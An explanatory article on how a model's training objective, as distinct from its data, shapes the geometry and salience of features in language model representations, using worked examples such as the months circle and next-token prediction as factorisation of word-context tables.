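# How the training objective shapes which features a model's representations are organised around

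## What an objective is, and what it means for a feature to be salient

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns probabilities for words. Engineers train it by choosing a measure of how bad its predictions are, then adjusting the network's weights over billions or trillions of words to reduce that measure. The procedure contains no instructions about grammar, geography or the calendar, yet people who study the numbers inside trained models keep finding structure they recognise. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024) studied GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, which both learned by predicting the next word, and found that the internal states for the twelve months lie around a circle in calendar order.

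That circle could have come from the word-prediction objective, the text, the network's design, the random weights it starts from, or the training algorithm. The text is a plausible cause because *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports the same circle in word embeddings, much simpler models that learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. We need some fairly exact vocabulary to tell these possible causes apart.

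A *representation* is the vector of activations that a network computes for an input at a given layer and position. The small version of GPT-2 breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token at each of its 12 layers. A *feature* is a property of the input that the representation encodes, usually as a direction in the space of these vectors. Some features need more than one direction. For example, the months of the year can be represented as points on a circle, which lies in a plane. The *objective*, also called the loss, is the quantity that training minimises.

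### The three parts of an objective

A model trained by next-token prediction on the sentence "The fair opens in April and closes in May" must give a probability to "April" from "The fair opens in" alone. A model trained by masked prediction may be given the whole sentence with "April" blanked out, in which case "May" narrows the choice. In both cases, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word. It is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

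An objective specifies what training hides from the model, what the model must predict, and how its errors are scored. In the formulas below, x is the input, x̂ is the network's reconstruction of it, and p is a probability the model assigns.

| Objective | Hidden | Predicted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | every later token | the next token | −Σₜ log p(xₜ given x₁ … xₜ₋₁) |
| Masked prediction | a fixed share of the tokens | the hidden tokens | −Σ log p(xᵢ given the visible tokens), over hidden i |
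| Masked diffusion | a random share s of the tokens, from almost none to all | the hidden tokens | −(1/s) Σ log p(xᵢ given the visible tokens), over hidden i |
| Reconstruction | part of the input, or whatever a narrow layer cannot carry | the raw input | ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Latent prediction | part of the input | a representation of the hidden part | ‖g(visible part) − f(hidden part)‖² |
| Supervised labels | a label y attached to the input | the label | −log p(y given x) |
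| Reward | which outputs score well | no fixed target; the model produces an output y | −R(x, y), averaged over the model's own outputs |

The first three rows are all *word prediction* and differ only in what is hidden, though their names suggest larger differences. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of masked prediction in which the mask covers everything to the right. Masked diffusion takes its name from image generators that turn noise into pictures, but its "noise" is blanked-out words. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) draw a masking share at random for each training text, blank out tokens at that rate, and count only the errors on the blanks. They divide by the share so that lightly masked texts don't count for less than heavily masked ones. The result is an upper bound on the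 negative log-probability of the whole text, so the trained model can write from scratch, starting with all blanks and filling them in over several rounds. The model still predicts words, and the logarithm of a word's probability still sets the penalty. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2024) derives the loss as a weighted average of ordinary masked-prediction losses.

The fourth and fifth rows change the target. Reconstruction penalises every error in the raw input, relevant or not, in proportion to its squared size. Latent prediction, whose best-known family is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), replaces the raw input with a representation of it. One network, f, turns the hidden part of the input into a vector, and another, g, is trained to predict that vector from the visible part. The target is therefore also learned, and f can drop unpredictable detail.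 With reward, there is no correct answer to compare against, only a score for the model's output.

### Decodable, salient and used

When people say that a model "represents" the months, or that months are "prominent" in it, they can mean at least three things. To distinguish these meanings with a toy example, suppose a representation has two coordinates, h = (3a, b), where a and b are independent and each equals +1 or −1 with equal probability. Say a records whether a sentence is about sport, and b records whether it is in the past tense.

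A feature is *decodable* if a simple classifier can predict it from the representation. Researchers usually test this with a *probe*, a small classifier or regression trained on a frozen network's representations. Here the sign of the first coordinate gives the topic and the sign of the second gives the tense. A probe gets both right every time, so the two features are equally decodable.

They are far from equal in size. The first coordinate has variance 9 and the second has variance 1, so topic accounts for 90% of the total and tense for 10%. Two sentences that differ only in tense lie 2 units apart, while two that differ only in topic lie 6 apart, and so a search for similar sentences returns sentences on the same topic. Topic is *salient*: it accounts for a large share of the representation's variance, and similarities between inputs mostly follow it. (A later layer could divide the first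 coordinate by three and lose nothing, which is a first hint that the loss alone does not fix these shares.)

Most of the standard tools measure salience. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which the representations vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. In the toy case, the first component is topic. *Singular values* also measure this variation. If the representations are put in a table, one row per input, and the average row is subtracted from each, the table has one singular value for each principal component, and the square of that value is proportional to the component's variance. In the toy case, the singular values are in the ratio 3 to 1, so the variances are in the ratio 9 to 1.

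*Representational similarity measures* compare two networks by how each arranges the same inputs. A common one, linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), runs from 0 to 1 and depends heavily on variance, as the toy case shows. Linear CKA is 0.99 between h and a second network's representation (3a, c), where c is unrelated to b, even though the two share only the topic. It is just 0.22 between h and (a, 3b), which contains exactly the same information as h at different scales.

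Real networks produce gaps at least as wide. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of binary inputs: an easy one, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others is odd. They measured salience by running a regression from the feature to the representation, the reverse of a probe, and taking the share of variance explained:

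R² = 1 − E‖W f(x) − h(x)‖² / E‖h(x)‖²

where f(x) is the feature's value, h(x) the representation with its average subtracted, and W the best linear map. (For the toy case this gives 0.9 and 0.1, as it should.) The networks learned both features perfectly and needed both equally for their outputs. In the version that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report, the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%.

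Salience also depends on which inputs are sampled, so a claim that months or weekdays are salient needs to specify a set of texts. When Engels and colleagues collected the states that fire on month and weekday names, the circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, behind a first component that tracked intensity. In calendar arithmetic prompts, the circle occupied the top two components at many layers. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) used sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven weekdays. There, the first component corresponded to the time of day, and the weekday circle appeared in the next two.

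The third property is use. A feature is *used* if removing or altering it changes the model's output, so testing for use requires an intervention. In the toy case, a next layer that reads only the second coordinate uses tense and ignores topic, even if topic accounts for most of the variance. GPT-2 comes close to this. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026), a single-author preprint, finds that two directions carry 90% of the variance in GPT-2's final layer and that removing the variation along them barely affects performance. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, however, raises perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better) from 29 to 269. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports the same concentration of variance in GPT-2's middle layers and similar damage from keeping only the highest-variance directions. Not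 all next-token models show this concentration. Quemy finds that Pythia-70m needs 309 directions to reach 90% of the variance.

Decodability also does not reliably indicate whether a network uses a feature. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer networks on strings of balanced brackets. A probe could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting the directions it relied on did not hurt performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking a single attention link, from each closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. However, further interventions showed that the decodable directions help compute where that link should point, so a deletion that has no effect at one place in a network does not show that the feature is unused everywhere.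 Conversely, in vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds positions in the middle layers where probes recover little about the count but swapping in another image's activations still flips the answer.

The calendar circles show how hard it can be to say whether a feature is "used". GPT-2 has the months circle but answers only 10 of 144 month-arithmetic questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do much better, and when Engels and colleagues moved the representation of the starting day or month to another point on its circle, the models' answers changed to match. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found ordinary addition rather than the rotation that this result suggests: for six months after August, the model computes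 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The two findings are compatible because moving the representation at the word "August" changes which month goes into the sum, and the model does the sum at a later position, in a layer where probes do not yet find a circle for the answer.

### What it would take to show that the objective did it

The claim that an objective made a feature salient is a claim about what would have happened under a different objective. It can be tested by training a second network with the same data, architecture, amount of computation and starting weights, but a different objective. If months account for a different share of the variance in the second network, the objective caused the difference, at least for that dataset and architecture. If the share is the same, word prediction was at most one of several objectives that would have produced it.

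A probe may even find a feature in a network that has not been trained. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) probed networks that classify particle-detector events. In all 16 combinations of architecture and task, the score improved more between a constant guess and a probe on the randomly initialised network than it did when that network was then trained. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann could read their easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. A high probe score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from an untrained network. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) makes a related comparison and reports that speech models with the same form of objective share characteristic changes from layer to layer, which a randomly initialised model lacks.

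Few published comparisons meet the full test, because retraining a large model is expensive and finished models are free to download. Downloaded models differ in many ways at once:

- **Data.** *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) credits the objective for the lead of self-supervised and image–text models over supervised ones in recovering finger positions from images of hands, a gap of 0.15 in R². But those models also learned from different images, and in the same experiments a larger training set raised one supervised model by 0.05 with no change of objective.
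- **Architecture.** *MOSAIC* (2026) compares models of tissue images and finds that a shared objective predicts similar representations better than a shared architecture does. In one of its datasets the only supervised model is also the only purely convolutional one, so the two explanations partly coincide.
- **Starting weights and history.** *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) shows that a temporary switch to next-token prediction leaves lasting traces in a masked-prediction model. Its comparison with a switch in the other direction involves another model family and another language, and the paper itself calls that comparison confounded.

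Even "the same amount of computation" is ambiguous. Next-token prediction scores a guess at every position of a text, while masked diffusion scores only the masked positions, on average half of them, so two models trained on the same number of words are scored on different numbers of predictions. How closely the compared models match can also vary within a single paper. Nie and colleagues gave their one-billion-parameter diffusion model and its next-token baseline the same architecture and data, but at eight billion parameters they compared their model, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, with LLaMA3 8B, trained on 15 trillion.

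*Seq vs Seq* (2025) released a suite of paired models that is the nearest thing to a clean test in language. The models in each pair share the same data, architecture and training recipe, but one is trained by masked prediction and the other by next-token prediction. The next-token model also has a causal mask, which stops each position from drawing on later ones. The mask is part of the objective because it hides the tokens the model is trained to predict, but it also limits what every layer can compute. In the example sentence, the vector for "April" cannot include information from the later word "May".

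## How next-token prediction turns word statistics into directions

Training paired models can reveal that an objective changes a representation, but it does not explain how. For next-token prediction, the explanation starts at the model's output, where the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The network turns a context x (all the words so far) into a vector h(x), the last layer's representation at the latest position. The model also stores a vector of the same length for each word in its vocabulary. The dot product of a word's vector with h(x) is the word's *logit*, or raw score. Stacking the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W makes the whole list of logits Wh(x), and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

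p(z given x) = exp(w_z · h(x)) / Σᵥ exp(wᵥ · h(x))

The same context can occur many times in a text with different words after it. Let p̂ⱼ(z) be the fraction of the time that word z follows context j, and let πⱼ be the share of training examples that have context j. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over the text, is then

−Σⱼ πⱼ Σ_z p̂ⱼ(z) log p(z given j)

Differentiating with respect to the context vector hⱼ gives

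πⱼ × (average word vector under the model's predictions − average word vector under the text)

Training moves against this gradient, so each step pulls a context vector towards the vectors of words that follow that context in the text and pushes it away from the vectors of words the model currently predicts. If the same words follow two contexts equally often, both context vectors are pulled towards the same point and move closer together. The gradient for a word vector has the same form, so the vectors of words that follow the same contexts also move closer together.

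### Where the vectors end up

A softmax never gives any word a probability of exactly zero. So if "tulip" never follows "It barks", the loss keeps falling however far the logit of "tulip" sinks below that of "dog". When two words both follow a context, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between their logits. If "tea" follows 90% of the time and "coffee" 10%, that gap is log 9, or about 2.2.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out what happens to the vectors as a result. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the context vectors, so that WH contains every logit. Late in training,

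WH ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

where L_in stays finite and encodes the frequencies, while the number R grows without limit. L_mm depends only on which words ever follow which contexts, so it comes to dominate. In the limit, any two contexts with the same set of possible next words point in the same direction, whatever the frequencies. A context with 90% tea and 10% coffee lines up with one that has 10% tea and 90% coffee. The gaps of 2.2 and −2.2 are still there, but they are negligible next to vectors that keep getting longer.

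A simple table approximates L_mm well. Let S have one row for each of the N words and one column for each context, with a 1 where the word follows the context at least once and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the same number to all the logits for a context changes none of the probabilities, so only differences between words matter. Subtracting each column's average removes the irrelevant part:

S̃ = (I − (1/N) 1 1ᵀ) S

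where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, then apply the singular value decomposition S̃ = UΣVᵀ, which splits the table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between words (a column of U) with a contrast between contexts (a column of V), and its singular value σ measures its strength. Up to overall size, the trained vectors are

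W = U Σ^½ R and H = Rᵀ Σ^½ Vᵀ

where R is now a rotation. The variance of the word vectors along each contrast is therefore proportional to its singular value. In other words, a distinction between words is salient to the extent that the text's contexts respect it.

The derivation needs some strong assumptions. It treats every context vector as a free variable, as if the network could place each context wherever it liked, and minimises

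loss(WH) + (λ/2)‖W‖² + (λ/2)‖H‖²

Real networks compute context vectors from shared weights, so changing one context's vector changes others. The derivation also lets the penalty λ shrink to zero, as a stand-in for training forever. The penalty still matters as it shrinks, because the loss depends only on the product WH. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, and the penalty favours the pair that splits each singular value equally between words and contexts (see "What the objective leaves undecided"). The derivation also requires the vectors to have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words. Language models normally have far fewer. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,304 numbers. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a model with too few dimensions keeps the contrasts with the largest singular values, and this happened in a small simulation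 with three dimensions and a simpler loss. S̃ is also only a proxy for L_mm. The proof that they match covers symmetric cases, and the other support is experimental.

In one of those experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer, 128-dimensional transformer on simplified children's stories with 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained it until its loss was within about 10⁻⁴ of the lowest possible value. The similarities between its context vectors, and between its word vectors, closely resembled the pattern they had predicted from the text alone. A 12-layer model trained on 100 stories also followed the simple table. These models meet the theory's conditions by design, so the results show that the prediction can hold despite a transformer's shared weights, but not that a large model gets anywhere near the limit.

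### Four words and three contexts

Suppose a vocabulary contains only "dog", "cat", "rose" and "tulip", and the text contains three contexts. "It breathes" allows dog and cat, "It photosynthesises" allows rose and tulip, and "It barks" allows only dog. The table below gives the entries of S, with the centred values in brackets.

| | It breathes | It photosynthesises | It barks |
|---|---|---|---|
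| dog | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (0.75) |
| cat | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−0.5) | 0 (−0.25) |
| rose | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−0.25) |
| tulip | 0 (−0.5) | 1 (0.5) | 0 (−0.25) |

The centred table has two non-zero singular values, about 1.52 and 0.66. Scaling the contrasts by the square roots of these values gives each word two coordinates:

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.77 | 0.49 |
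| cat | 0.44 | −0.64 |
| rose | −0.61 | 0.08 |
| tulip | −0.61 | 0.08 |

The first coordinate mainly separates animals from plants, and the second mainly separates dog from cat. The variance splits between them 1.52 to 0.66, or about 70% to 30%. Although nobody labelled any word as an animal, the animal direction exists because two of the three contexts separate animals from plants. It accounts for more of the variance because only one context separates dog from cat. No context separates rose from tulip, so they have the same vector.

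Suppose the model trains on the same text but predicts only the length of the next word. "Dog" and "cat" both have three letters, "rose" has four and "tulip" has five. "It breathes" and "It barks" now have the same target, a three-letter word, while the target for "It photosynthesises" can have four or five letters. The centred table has a single non-zero singular value, so only one direction remains. The vectors for "It breathes" and "It barks", which were about 72 degrees apart under word prediction, now coincide. The feature that separated these two contexts is gone, even though only dogs bark in the text.

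A real network might still keep some trace of the difference, since the word "barks" is in its input and may help it predict later text (the next section covers such cases). The example is only about what the objective itself rewards.

Under word prediction, the structure comes from contexts that share some of their next words but not all. If every context allowed exactly one word, and every word had the same number of contexts, all the singular values would be equal and no contrast would stand out more than another. Ordinary text never gets close to that balance, but researchers who study image classifiers know the resulting arrangement as part of *neural collapse*, in which the representations of the images in each class converge on one point and the points for different classes end up equally far apart.

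### Strong contrasts come first

The singular values also govern the order of learning, at least for a simpler loss. Zhao and Thrampoulidis replace cross-entropy with the squared error ‖S̃ − WH‖² and borrow a solution that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli derived in 2013 for two-layer linear networks. If the starting weights have the small size e^(−δ) and line up with the contrasts, the fraction of the k-th contrast that the model has learned at time t is

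aₖ(t) = 1 / (1 + (σₖ e^(2δ) − 1) e^(−2σₖt))

This stays near zero for a while, then climbs steeply to one at about t = δ/σₖ. The word side and the context side of a contrast each grow at a rate proportional to the other's size, so the contrast grows exponentially at a rate set by σₖ, and contrasts with smaller σₖ are learned later. In the four-word example, the animal–plant contrast is learned at about 0.66δ and the dog–cat contrast at about 1.52δ, more than twice as late.

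No such proof exists for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, so the evidence is experimental. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". By epoch 20 it had learned which words named animals and which named plants. Finer groups, such as organisms that live in water, appeared between epochs 40 and 200.

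In an appendix, Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider a text in which each context has exactly one next word, half the words have R contexts each, and the other half have only one. The singular values of the table that governs learning fall into three levels: √R for differences among common words, √((R+1)/2) for the split between common and rare words, and 1 for differences among rare words. The model therefore separates the common words from one another first. They then divide the squared errors on the common words' contexts by R. This makes the singular values equal, and in simulation the model learned all the contrasts at the same time. The data were the same in both runs, so the order of learning depended on both the word counts and the weight given to each error.

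It is harder to judge how much of this carries over to ordinary language. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables of 1,000 words by 10,000 contexts from children's stories and from Wikipedia. Single contrasts usually made no sense to a human reader. But when they grouped words by their signs on the top five to seven contrasts together, they found recognisable categories, including past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names in the stories, and months, numbers and units in Wikipedia. In the stories, the signs on two contrasts picked out verbs, a third split past from present tense, and a later one separated the "-ing" forms.

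Building the table for GPT-2 would have taken too much computation, so the researchers decomposed the model's own word vectors instead and found meaningful groups there too. This shows that GPT-2's strongest directions carry meaning. It is weaker evidence that those directions match the singular vectors of the text, because nobody computed the text's singular vectors for comparison. The researchers also chose how many contrasts to combine partly by how readable the groups looked.

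### Older models and a different count

Researchers were factorising tables of word counts long before large language models. Latent semantic analysis, which dates from 1990, applied the singular value decomposition to a table of words and documents. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, which learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near it. It seemed to be a different kind of method until Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014, as Zhao and colleagues recount, that with enough dimensions a common version of word2vec implicitly factorises a table of *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

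PMI(i, j) = log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) )

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. PMI is zero when two words occur near each other as often as they would by chance, and positive when they do so more often.

This table records how often words occur together, whereas S records only whether a word ever follows a context. PMI also compares each word with nearby words on both sides rather than with the whole preceding context. Different objectives therefore produce different tables from the same text.

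Karkada and colleagues use a close relative of PMI, the normalised co-occurrence matrix:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ( ½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ) )

If two words occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. The two stay close for moderate values, but M* always lies between −2 and 2, so rare pairs distort a squared-error fit less. Building on their earlier analysis of word2vec, they apply the same method as before, this time to M*, and take the word vectors from its eigenvectors, which the matrix only rescales. A word's coordinate along each eigenvector is its entry in that eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's absolute value.

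### Why the months lie on a circle

Now take only the 12 rows and 12 columns of M* that belong to the months. Suppose that how strongly two months attract each other in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so that January and February meet about as readily as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this property *translation symmetry*, and write it as

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ Pⱼ × C̃(distance between i and j)

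Every row of the table is then the row above it, shifted one place to the right and wrapped around at the end. Mathematicians know the eigenvectors of such tables exactly. They are waves around the year. Shifting the calendar by a month turns a sine wave into a mixture of the sine and the cosine with the same number of cycles, so the two waves must have the same eigenvalue. Together they give month m the coordinates

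( cos(2πkm/12), sin(2πkm/12) )

multiplied by a radius that depends on k, the number of cycles per year. For k = 1, the months lie on a circle in calendar order. For k = 2, they go around a smaller circle twice a year. Adding one of the k = 2 coordinates to the main circle bends it into a saddle, a shape that researchers have compared to a Pringle crisp.

The radius of each circle depends on how quickly the attraction fades with distance. In Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues find that it fades roughly exponentially. If the year runs from −1 to 1 and σ is the distance over which the attraction falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), the amplitude of the wave with n cycles is close to

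aₙ = √( 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) )

Faster waves are always weaker. If the attraction fades by a factor of e every three months, the exact formula for 12 months gives the first circle about 56% of the variance, the second 19% and the third 10%. So a plot of the two leading components shows a plain circle, and the ripples appear only when more components are plotted.

Karkada and colleagues tested the prediction on a Wikipedia corpus of 2.7 billion words and on the internal states of Gemma 2 2B for prompts such as "The month of the year is April". In both cases the plots closely resemble the theoretical curves. Among the word embeddings, only May sits off the circle, because "may" is also a verb. Gemma places May correctly when the prompt makes clear that the word means the month. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes, because the simple version of the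 argument does not account for the many negative eigenvalues of M*.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured the fit on a smaller Wikipedia sample. Distance in the calendar accounted for 87% of the variation in the month table. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual month positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when they shuffled the names.

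The same reasoning covers concepts that do not wrap around. Years form an open, rippled curve because the sequence does not loop from 2000 back to 1900. The curve for Wikipedia has small kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles breaks the symmetry between years. The same reasoning also explains why probes can read a year from a representation with no single "year" direction. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave the probe includes makes the estimate more precise.

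For US states, the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, as the theory predicts if nearby states tend to appear together in text. In Gemma, however, the most salient pattern separated states whose names take up two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. This pattern is unrelated to geography, so co-occurrence can explain the map without explaining every salient pattern. Karkada and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

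### Removing the months from each other's company

The months form a circle even without the evidence from sentences that mention two of them. Karkada and colleagues set all the month–month entries of M* to zero, the value for unrelated words, and recomputed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The circle kept the right order, and the similarities between months came close to the entries' original values.

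The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. The experiment instead edits the table directly, which avoids changing the counts of the other words in those sentences. But it does not show whether a language model trained on text without those sentences would still learn the circle.

The information survives because many other words have a season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by supposing that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

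P(i given t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is a bump that peaks at zero. If words depend on each other only through the season, the PMI of any two words depends only on the gap between their favourite times. The whole seasonal vocabulary then forms one large table with the same symmetry, and its eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. The edit touches only 144 entries, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely move.

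They also recovered the calendar order from a much smaller table of the 12 months and ten strongly seasonal words, even with the month–month entries blank. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The months circle therefore summarises how the use of a large part of the vocabulary changes over the year, which makes it harder to remove by filtering the text than a set of 12 words would suggest.

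### Symmetries beyond the calendar

In October 2026 Storan and colleagues extended the argument from shifts along a line or around a circle to any *group* of symmetries, meaning a set of moves that you can combine and undo. If applying the same move to two words never changes their entry in M*, the embedding must consist of wave-like patterns that belong to that group. Mathematicians call these patterns the entries of the group's irreducible representations, a sense of "representation" unrelated to neural networks. For the 12 shifts of the calendar, they are the sines and cosines above.

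The most convincing new case is music. Music theorists have long described two kinds of move on the 24 major and minor triads (three-note chords): transposition, which shifts a chord up or down, and inversion, which turns major chords into minor ones and back. In 371 chorales by Bach, a table that stays the same under both moves explains 82% of the variation in how often chords occur near each other, using only 19 free numbers. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure. The theory predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor chords, each in the order of the circle of fifths. The embeddings match this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98 per chord.

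Stars are a harder case. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found earlier in 2026 that large language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. If the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts this sphere and a series of finer patterns called *spherical harmonics*, the equivalent of faster waves on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found these patterns in the predicted order in five of the seven models they examined.

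They then looked for the same structure in books. From 24 astronomy books, they kept the four, totalling 131,000 tokens, in which the association between objects followed the objects' true positions in the sky. These gave a rough sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 to the true positions, compared with 0.22 when the names were shuffled. Using all 24 books would have been a stricter test, but their simulations suggest that a sample this small should give about 0.55 even if the theory is exactly right.

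The argument for large models has a gap. For the stars, Storan and colleagues checked the symmetry in the similarities between the model's activations, not in its training text. If those similarities depend only on angle, spherical harmonics follow mathematically. The finding describes the model's geometry well, but the claim that the training text produced that geometry rests on the small sample of books and the analogy with word embeddings, as Storan and colleagues partly acknowledge.

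### Whether the text or the objective deserves the credit

The circular arrangement of the months seems to come from the text rather than the objective, since Gemma and word2vec have different objectives and still arrange the months in the same way. Storan and colleagues also found the interleaved rings of chords in ChordBERT, a small model that learned by masked prediction. Word prediction may not be necessary either. Karkada and colleagues cite a report by Prieto and others (2026) that the months have cyclic correlations in Wikipedia. The report also found that nonlinear *autoencoders*, networks that learn to reconstruct their own input, represent the months as circles too. By this account, the autoencoders do something close to principal component analysis. Karkada and colleagues conclude that the geometry is largely independent of the task.

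However, the symmetry argument shows only that if a table treats all months alike, the vectors must be made of waves. It does not determine which table a model factorises. Any objective that keeps the months distinct and favours none of them will lead to a table with the same symmetry, and so to the same kinds of wave. The strength of each wave depends on the table's entries, which change with the objective. For example, a measure that exaggerates the attraction between neighbouring months puts more of the variance into the faster waves. The text can therefore fix the shape of the circle while the objective still affects how salient the circle is, just as changing the penalty for errors changed the order of learning in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simulation.

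The two theories differ on which statistic matters. In the limit that Zhao and colleagues study, only the difference between possible and impossible next words counts. But in a corpus of billions of words, every month follows "opens in" at some point, so a table of ones and zeros contains little information about seasons for short contexts like this one. The seasonal signal is in the frequencies, which that limit makes negligible. Since Gemma has a clear months circle, it is probably far from the limit. Or long contexts may make up for the loss, because most of them occur only once and so have a single recorded next word. None of these experiments can distinguish the two explanations.

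An objective can also destroy the symmetry. If training scored only the length of the next word, "February", "November" and "December" would all have the same target, eight letters, and "June" and "July" would both have the target four. Shifting the calendar by a month would no longer leave the table unchanged, and the theory would give no reason to expect a circle, even if the text were strongly seasonal. The autoencoders, word2vec and Gemma are all penalised in training for confusing one month with another. The circle appears to need both that penalty and seasonal text, and predicting the next word is only one way to supply the penalty.

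## Why models learn features that the next word does not need

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) lists findings that models trained to predict the next token also encode the state of a game board, the hidden process behind their training data, or words several places ahead. This is unexpected because a loss on the next token seems to reward only information that helps to predict that token. The gradient for the last layer's vectors, described above, does reward only such information.

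Models learn features that the next word does not need partly because vectors below the last layer also affect later predictions, since attention lets later positions use them. The last layer's vector at each position affects only the prediction of the next word. In "The fair opens in April and closes in May", the word after "April" is "and", which would be about as likely after any other month. But knowing that the fair opens in April helps the model predict "May" later in the sentence.

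Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for a token if some optimal predictor of that token does not use it. The label applies to one position at a time, so the month is close to useless at "April" but useful at the second "in".

### Three routes from the loss to a feature

Training lowers the sum of the losses Lⱼ, where Lⱼ is the penalty for the model's prediction at position j. To see which of these losses shape a particular vector, Rofin and colleagues pick one layer and one position i, and call the vector there h. They then compute every gradient twice, once as usual and once with h held constant during differentiation. If L̃ⱼ is the loss with h held constant, the difference ∇Lⱼ − ∇L̃ⱼ is the part of the gradient that passes through h. The total gradient then splits into three parts:

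- **Direct learning:** ∇Lᵢ − ∇L̃ᵢ
- **Pre-caching:** Σ (∇Lⱼ − ∇L̃ⱼ), over all later positions j > i
- **Circuit sharing:** Σ ∇L̃ⱼ, over all positions j

The parts add up to the full gradient because the terms with h held constant cancel. Direct learning changes the weights so that h helps predict the next token. Pre-caching, a term Rofin and colleagues borrow from Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), changes them so that h helps predict later tokens. Circuit sharing doesn't pass through h, but it still changes h because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training on "April showers" leads the network to record the month at "April", it will also record the month in the sentence about the fair, where the next word doesn't depend on it.

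Researchers can block the two indirect routes. *Myopic training*, which Wu and colleagues proposed, stops the loss at one position from sending gradients into the vectors at any other position. Later positions can still use the earlier vectors, but those vectors are not trained to be useful to them. *Untied training* uses one set of weights up to position m and another set after it, so what the network learns at positions after m cannot carry over to earlier positions through shared weights.

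In principle, myopic training is more damaging than untied training. Some computations need two layers of attention, with the first computing information that the second uses. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If the first layer's information never helps predict the token right after the position where it is computed, a myopic model gets no signal to learn to compute it, but an untied model still does.

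Rofin and colleagues checked this reasoning on two artificial tasks with a vocabulary of three tokens. In *Majority*, the first ten tokens are random and the next ten are drawn from the most frequent tokens among the first ten. In *Conditioned Majority*, the next ten are instead drawn from the tokens that most often came right after "A". For *Majority*, the researchers probed for the most frequent token so far, and for *Conditioned Majority*, whether the preceding token was "A". Neither feature can help predict the first ten tokens, because they are random.

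Across ten random seeds, two-layer networks with both indirect routes blocked had the weakest representation of these features in the random half. Restoring either route substantially improved the probe results. The myopic networks also failed to learn Conditioned Majority at all, whether or not they shared weights across positions.

### Board squares that do not affect the next move

In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and the position determines which moves are legal. Researchers have trained transformers, known as OthelloGPT, only on lists of moves and then recovered the board position from their internal vectors. Vafa and colleagues later found that this internal representation of the board is fragile, especially when two different positions allow the same next moves.

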